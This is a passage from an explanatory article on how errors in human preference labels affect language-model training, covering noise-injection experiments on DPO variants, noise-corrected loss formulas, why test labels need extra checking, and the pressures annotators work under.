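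They prove an upper limit on the trained model's error. For a large enough budget, this limit is lowest with one label per item if annotators are right at least 82.5% of the time. The example's 80% accuracy is just below that threshold, and under their formula, three labels per item would lower the limit by only about 6%. A lower limit also doesn't guarantee a lower error.

One experiment simulated far worse annotators sorting images into ten categories. A fifth of the annotators were always right and the rest guessed, so only about 28% of labels were right. The new method still worked best with one label per item, while a standard method that estimates annotators' reliability from their agreement improved as the number of labels per item rose from one to five. One label per item was also best with real annotators' labels for photographs.

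The proof assumes that each annotator labels many items, that the software assigns items at random, and that a person's chance of error depends only on the item's true category. Preference labels may not meet these conditions. A model that had learned the annotators' shared preference for long responses would also rate the careful annotators as unreliable.

When training items are cheap and annotators are right at least 80% of the time, the evidence favours one label for most items, plus a small set labelled by more than one annotator to measure reliability. But this evidence comes mainly from classification tasks with simulated errors, so a large project should test the choice on its own data. A team could copy the design of *Clean or Annotate* (2021), which starts with items that already have several labels and compares training on 12,000 items with one randomly chosen label each against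 training on 4,000 items with three labels each.

A team can give some items more labels than others. Sheng and colleagues found that buying extra labels for the items whose labels disagreed most wasted them on a small set of items. If annotators are right 60% of the time, an item with 600 votes for A and 400 for B is almost certainly an A, despite the disagreement. An item with three votes for A and none for B still has a 23% chance of being a B. The best method combined the uncertainty left by the votes with a model's uncertainty about the item. It raised average accuracy to 79.5%, compared with 73.7% from spreading the extra labels evenly.

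### Adding errors on purpose

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured the effect of wrong labels by introducing them deliberately. They used a larger reward model's scores to determine which of two summaries or conversational responses was better. They then made between 5% and 50% of the labels wrong, either purely at random, more often on close pairs, or by adding random error to the reward model's scores, and trained T5-Large, a small language model with 770 million parameters, on the result. None of these methods favoured a particular kind of response, so the experiment did not measure the effect of systematic error.

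Training on more errors always gave worse results, especially when the error rate was already high. When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, raising the error rate by 10 percentage points lowered the trained model's win rate against its starting version by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still won more than half the time with 45% errors, but it lost more often than it won with 50%. The three kinds of error had similar effects.

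The trade-off between label quality and volume helps explain why training can still work with so many errors. At a 45% error rate, 100,000 labels are worth about 1,000 perfect ones, which may be enough for a small improvement. However, the same reward model defined the right answers and scored the results, so the test conditions were cleaner than usual.

Experiments from 2026 on newer methods and larger models also show clear damage at moderate error rates. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a reward model to compare models trained on partly reversed labels with a model trained on the original labels. A win rate of 50% would mean that the two were equally good. With ordinary direct preference optimization (DPO), the model trained on partly reversed labels won 45.9% of comparisons when 10% of labels were reversed and 34.5% when 30% were reversed.

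Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with 20% of the labels reversed at random. They scored it on AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares responses with those of a reference model and adjusts for length. The reversed labels lowered the score from 32.1% to 25.1% for SimPO, a relative of DPO, and from 35.7% to 27.8% for GAPO, the researchers' own method. GAPO still scored higher. It lost slightly more than SimPO, but the difference in losses is under one point, which is within the variation between training runs.

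*CompassDPO* (2026) reports the same pattern for safety labels. When up to 30% of the labels were reversed at random, every method it tested got worse, and ordinary DPO was highly sensitive to the errors.

The "clean" labels in these experiments may already contain errors. If 10% of labels are already wrong and researchers reverse 20% of all labels at random, 26% will be wrong. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, two methods that correct for suspicious labels scored 52.8% and 53.8% against ordinary DPO before researchers reversed any labels. Existing errors would explain this advantage, though the methods may help for other reasons.

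Gao and colleagues say that 20% to 40% of the preference labels used in practice are wrong, and later papers repeat this range. The paper's figures for human annotators measure how often they disagree with a reference judgement, and some of that disagreement probably reflects taste rather than error. A team therefore can't use this range to estimate how much damage its own label errors do.

Fewer experiments add systematic errors. *When Human Preferences Flip* describes a method that calculates a chance of error from the features of each pair and reverses every label whose chance exceeds a threshold, so the same kinds of pair always have wrong labels. Cho and colleagues reversed labels in Anthropic's data in a way that favoured shorter responses, then trained Pythia-2.8B on the result. When they reversed 20% or more, Dr. DPO, a method built to tolerate wrong labels, did worse than ordinary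 DPO. GAPO also declined, but more gradually.

All these experiments vary the share of wrong labels without adjusting the number of items to match, so they can't show whether 30,000 labels at 80% accuracy would train a better chatbot than 10,000 at 89.6%.

### Training that allows for errors

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues changed the training formula so that random errors cancel on average. DPO gives the model a penalty, or loss, for each label. If the model assigns probability P to the recorded choice, the loss is −ln P. The corrected version is:

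corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss for the recorded label − ε × loss for the opposite label] / (1 − 2ε)

Suppose response A is better, the model gives it an 88% chance of being preferred, and 20% of labels are wrong.

| Recorded label | How often | Ordinary loss | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | 80% | 0.13 | −0.54 |
| B (wrong) | 20% | 2.13 | 2.79 |
| Average | | 0.53 | 0.13 |

The average corrected loss is 0.13, which is what the ordinary loss would be if every label were right. The formula doesn't identify which labels are wrong. It increases the effect of every label on the model, and the right labels outweigh the wrong ones because there are more of them. Compared with perfect labels, this takes about 2.8 times as much data when 20% of the labels are wrong and 25 times as much when 40% are wrong.

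The researchers tested the method by training GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews from 10,000 pairs with 40% of the labels reversed. Ordinary DPO scored 0.88 and the corrected version scored 0.99, the same as a model trained on correct labels. The task suited the method because the errors were random and the researchers had kept only pairs with a clear enough winner. In the harder safety test in *CompassDPO*, the same correction slowed the decline in performance, but the drop was still noticeable at higher error rates.

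The method also requires the error rate, ε, which the theory assumes the team knows. In practice, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues suggest trying several values and keeping the one that works best on held-out labels. On Anthropic's data they tried 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and 10% worked best. This doesn't show that 10% of the labels were wrong, because the held-out labels came from the same dataset and could contain the same errors.

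Setting ε too high can exaggerate real preferences. If a share q of the labels favours A, the corrected formula trains the model towards:

(q − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

Suppose that 70% of people sincerely prefer A and nobody makes a mistake. With ε set to 20%, the model learns that 83% prefer A. If the true share is 80%, it learns that 100% prefer A.

In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider it unrealistic to estimate ε precisely. They propose a different loss and prove that it still finds the right solution if the team sets ε too high. Their proof assumes that, without mistakes, everyone would prefer the same response in each pair. That is reasonable for a line of algebra, but for a matter of taste their loss would turn the same 70% into 83%.

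Neither correction repairs systematic error, because both apply one error rate to every label. In the earlier example, 70% of annotators always choose the longer response and the rest choose the correct one, so 35% of the labels are wrong. When the shorter response is correct, the first correction, with ε set to 35%, raises the longer response's share of the labels from 70% to 117%. The model can't assign a probability above 100%, so training keeps pushing it towards the wrong response. A separate error rate for these pairs could solve the problem, but the team would need verified labels to identify them.

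Some newer methods estimate the reliability of each label instead. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, at most half of the labels flagged as reversed were actually reversed. The method therefore gives suspicious labels less weight rather than reversing them, which fits the earlier finding that reversing such labels often does harm.

### Why test labels need more checking

Random errors in training labels partly cancel, and a good test can reveal the damage from the rest, but errors in test labels directly distort the result. If the test set has the same length bias as the training set in the example above, a model that always picks the correct response will score 65% and one that always picks the longer response will score 85%, so a team that trusted this test would choose the worse model.

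The problem is most severe when failures are rare. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful response 0.01% of the time, and annotators mislabel 0.1% of responses. The table shows what they would report for a million responses, before and after an improvement that removes 90% of the failures.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| Real failures reported | 100 | 10 |
| Harmless responses reported as failures | 1,000 | 1,000 |
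| Measured failure rate | 0.11% | 0.101% |

The measured failure rate is 11 times the true rate, and about 91% of the reported failures are labelling errors. If the chatbot's true failure rate fell tenfold, the measured rate would fall by only 8%. Even with a million labels each before and after the improvement, this change would be hard to distinguish from chance.

A team can remove most of the false alarms by having a second person check the 1,100 reported failures. If that person also errs 0.1% of the time, independently of the first annotators, about one false alarm will remain. This takes far fewer labels than judging all million responses twice. The second check won't find failures that the first annotators missed, but if they missed a random 10% of failures, the measured rate would be only a tenth too low. Finding subtle failures that everyone misses would take a separate search.

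An error rate of 0.1% does little harm to ordinary training data, where each label would still be worth 99.6% of a perfect one. But it would harm a detector trained to recognise these rare failures, because about nine in ten of the examples labelled "failure" would be mislabelled.

It therefore makes sense to spend more on each test item than on each training item. Redwood did this by collecting one label for most training passages and two for every test passage. The test set is also usually much smaller. For a project with 30,000 training items and 1,000 test items, two extra labels on every test item would add only about 6% to the total number of labels.

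### The pace of the work

Checking also takes time, and delay can make preference labels less useful. Lambert explains that the best labels compare responses from the model in training or a closely related one, so labels that a team can't use promptly often go stale. Companies therefore have a legitimate reason to want labels quickly, besides wanting to pay for fewer hours.

The exchange rate suggests that losing some accuracy to get more labels can be worthwhile. If annotators work twice as fast and produce 60,000 labels instead of 30,000 for the same pay, the training data will be worth more even if accuracy falls from 80%, as long as it stays above about 71%. This holds only if the extra errors are random, and errors caused by hurried shortcuts often aren't. The calculation also doesn't apply to test data, where faster work makes the results less reliable.

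Workers describe pressure that could easily lead to shortcuts. Bianet, a Turkish news site, interviewed a communications expert, whom it called Victoria, who worked on a leading AI company's project through a labour broker. Soon after she started, the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and workers received no pay for tasks that ran over. The workforce also tripled. Victoria had been billing 20 hours a week, but billed only three hours in total over her last two weeks and spent unpaid time refreshing the page in case a task appeared. She said team leaders rarely answered questions about faulty tasks or changing guidelines.

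This is one anonymous account, and it doesn't measure label quality. But a rule like this gives annotators a reason to rush. Suppose a careful judgement takes 6 minutes on an easy item and 12 on a hard one, and the limit is 10 minutes. An annotator who reads carefully will earn nothing on the hard items, while one who guesses will be paid for all of them. The pressure to rush is therefore greatest on the hard items, where people are already most likely to make mistakes.

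A larger set of reports comes from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), which is part of the Communications Workers of America, and the advocacy group TechEquity. The two groups surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 in depth.

| Finding | Result |
|---|---|
| Regularly received tasks without adequate training | 87% |
| Spent at least 3 hours a week waiting for tasks | 66% |
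| Spent more than 8 hours a week waiting | 26% |
| Received pay for time when no tasks were available | 30% |
| Median hourly wage | $15 |
| Median paid hours per week | 29 |

Among the workers who receive an estimated time for each task, more than half said the estimate was often too short to do the task accurately. Unpaid waiting also lowers their real wage. Someone who earns $15 an hour for 29 hours and waits another eight without pay makes about $11.80 for each hour at the computer. Because waiting is unpaid, workers have a reason to take any task that appears, even one they don't feel trained to do.

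The survey is good evidence that these complaints extend beyond a few unhappy people, but the percentages are uncertain. Even a random sample of 160 would have a margin of error of up to 8 points. The two organisations campaign for better conditions, and people with complaints may have been more willing to respond. The respondents also did many kinds of data work, including rating search results, so the figures don't describe preference labelling specifically.

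The survey's main limitation is that it asked workers whether they had enough time but didn't measure the accuracy of their labels. Workers who feel rushed may still label accurately, and having enough time may not stop a worker from repeating the same mistake. A company could test the effect of time directly by giving randomly chosen annotators more time than others on the same items and comparing both groups' labels with verified answers. It should also check whether the rushed group's errors tend to favor longer responses.
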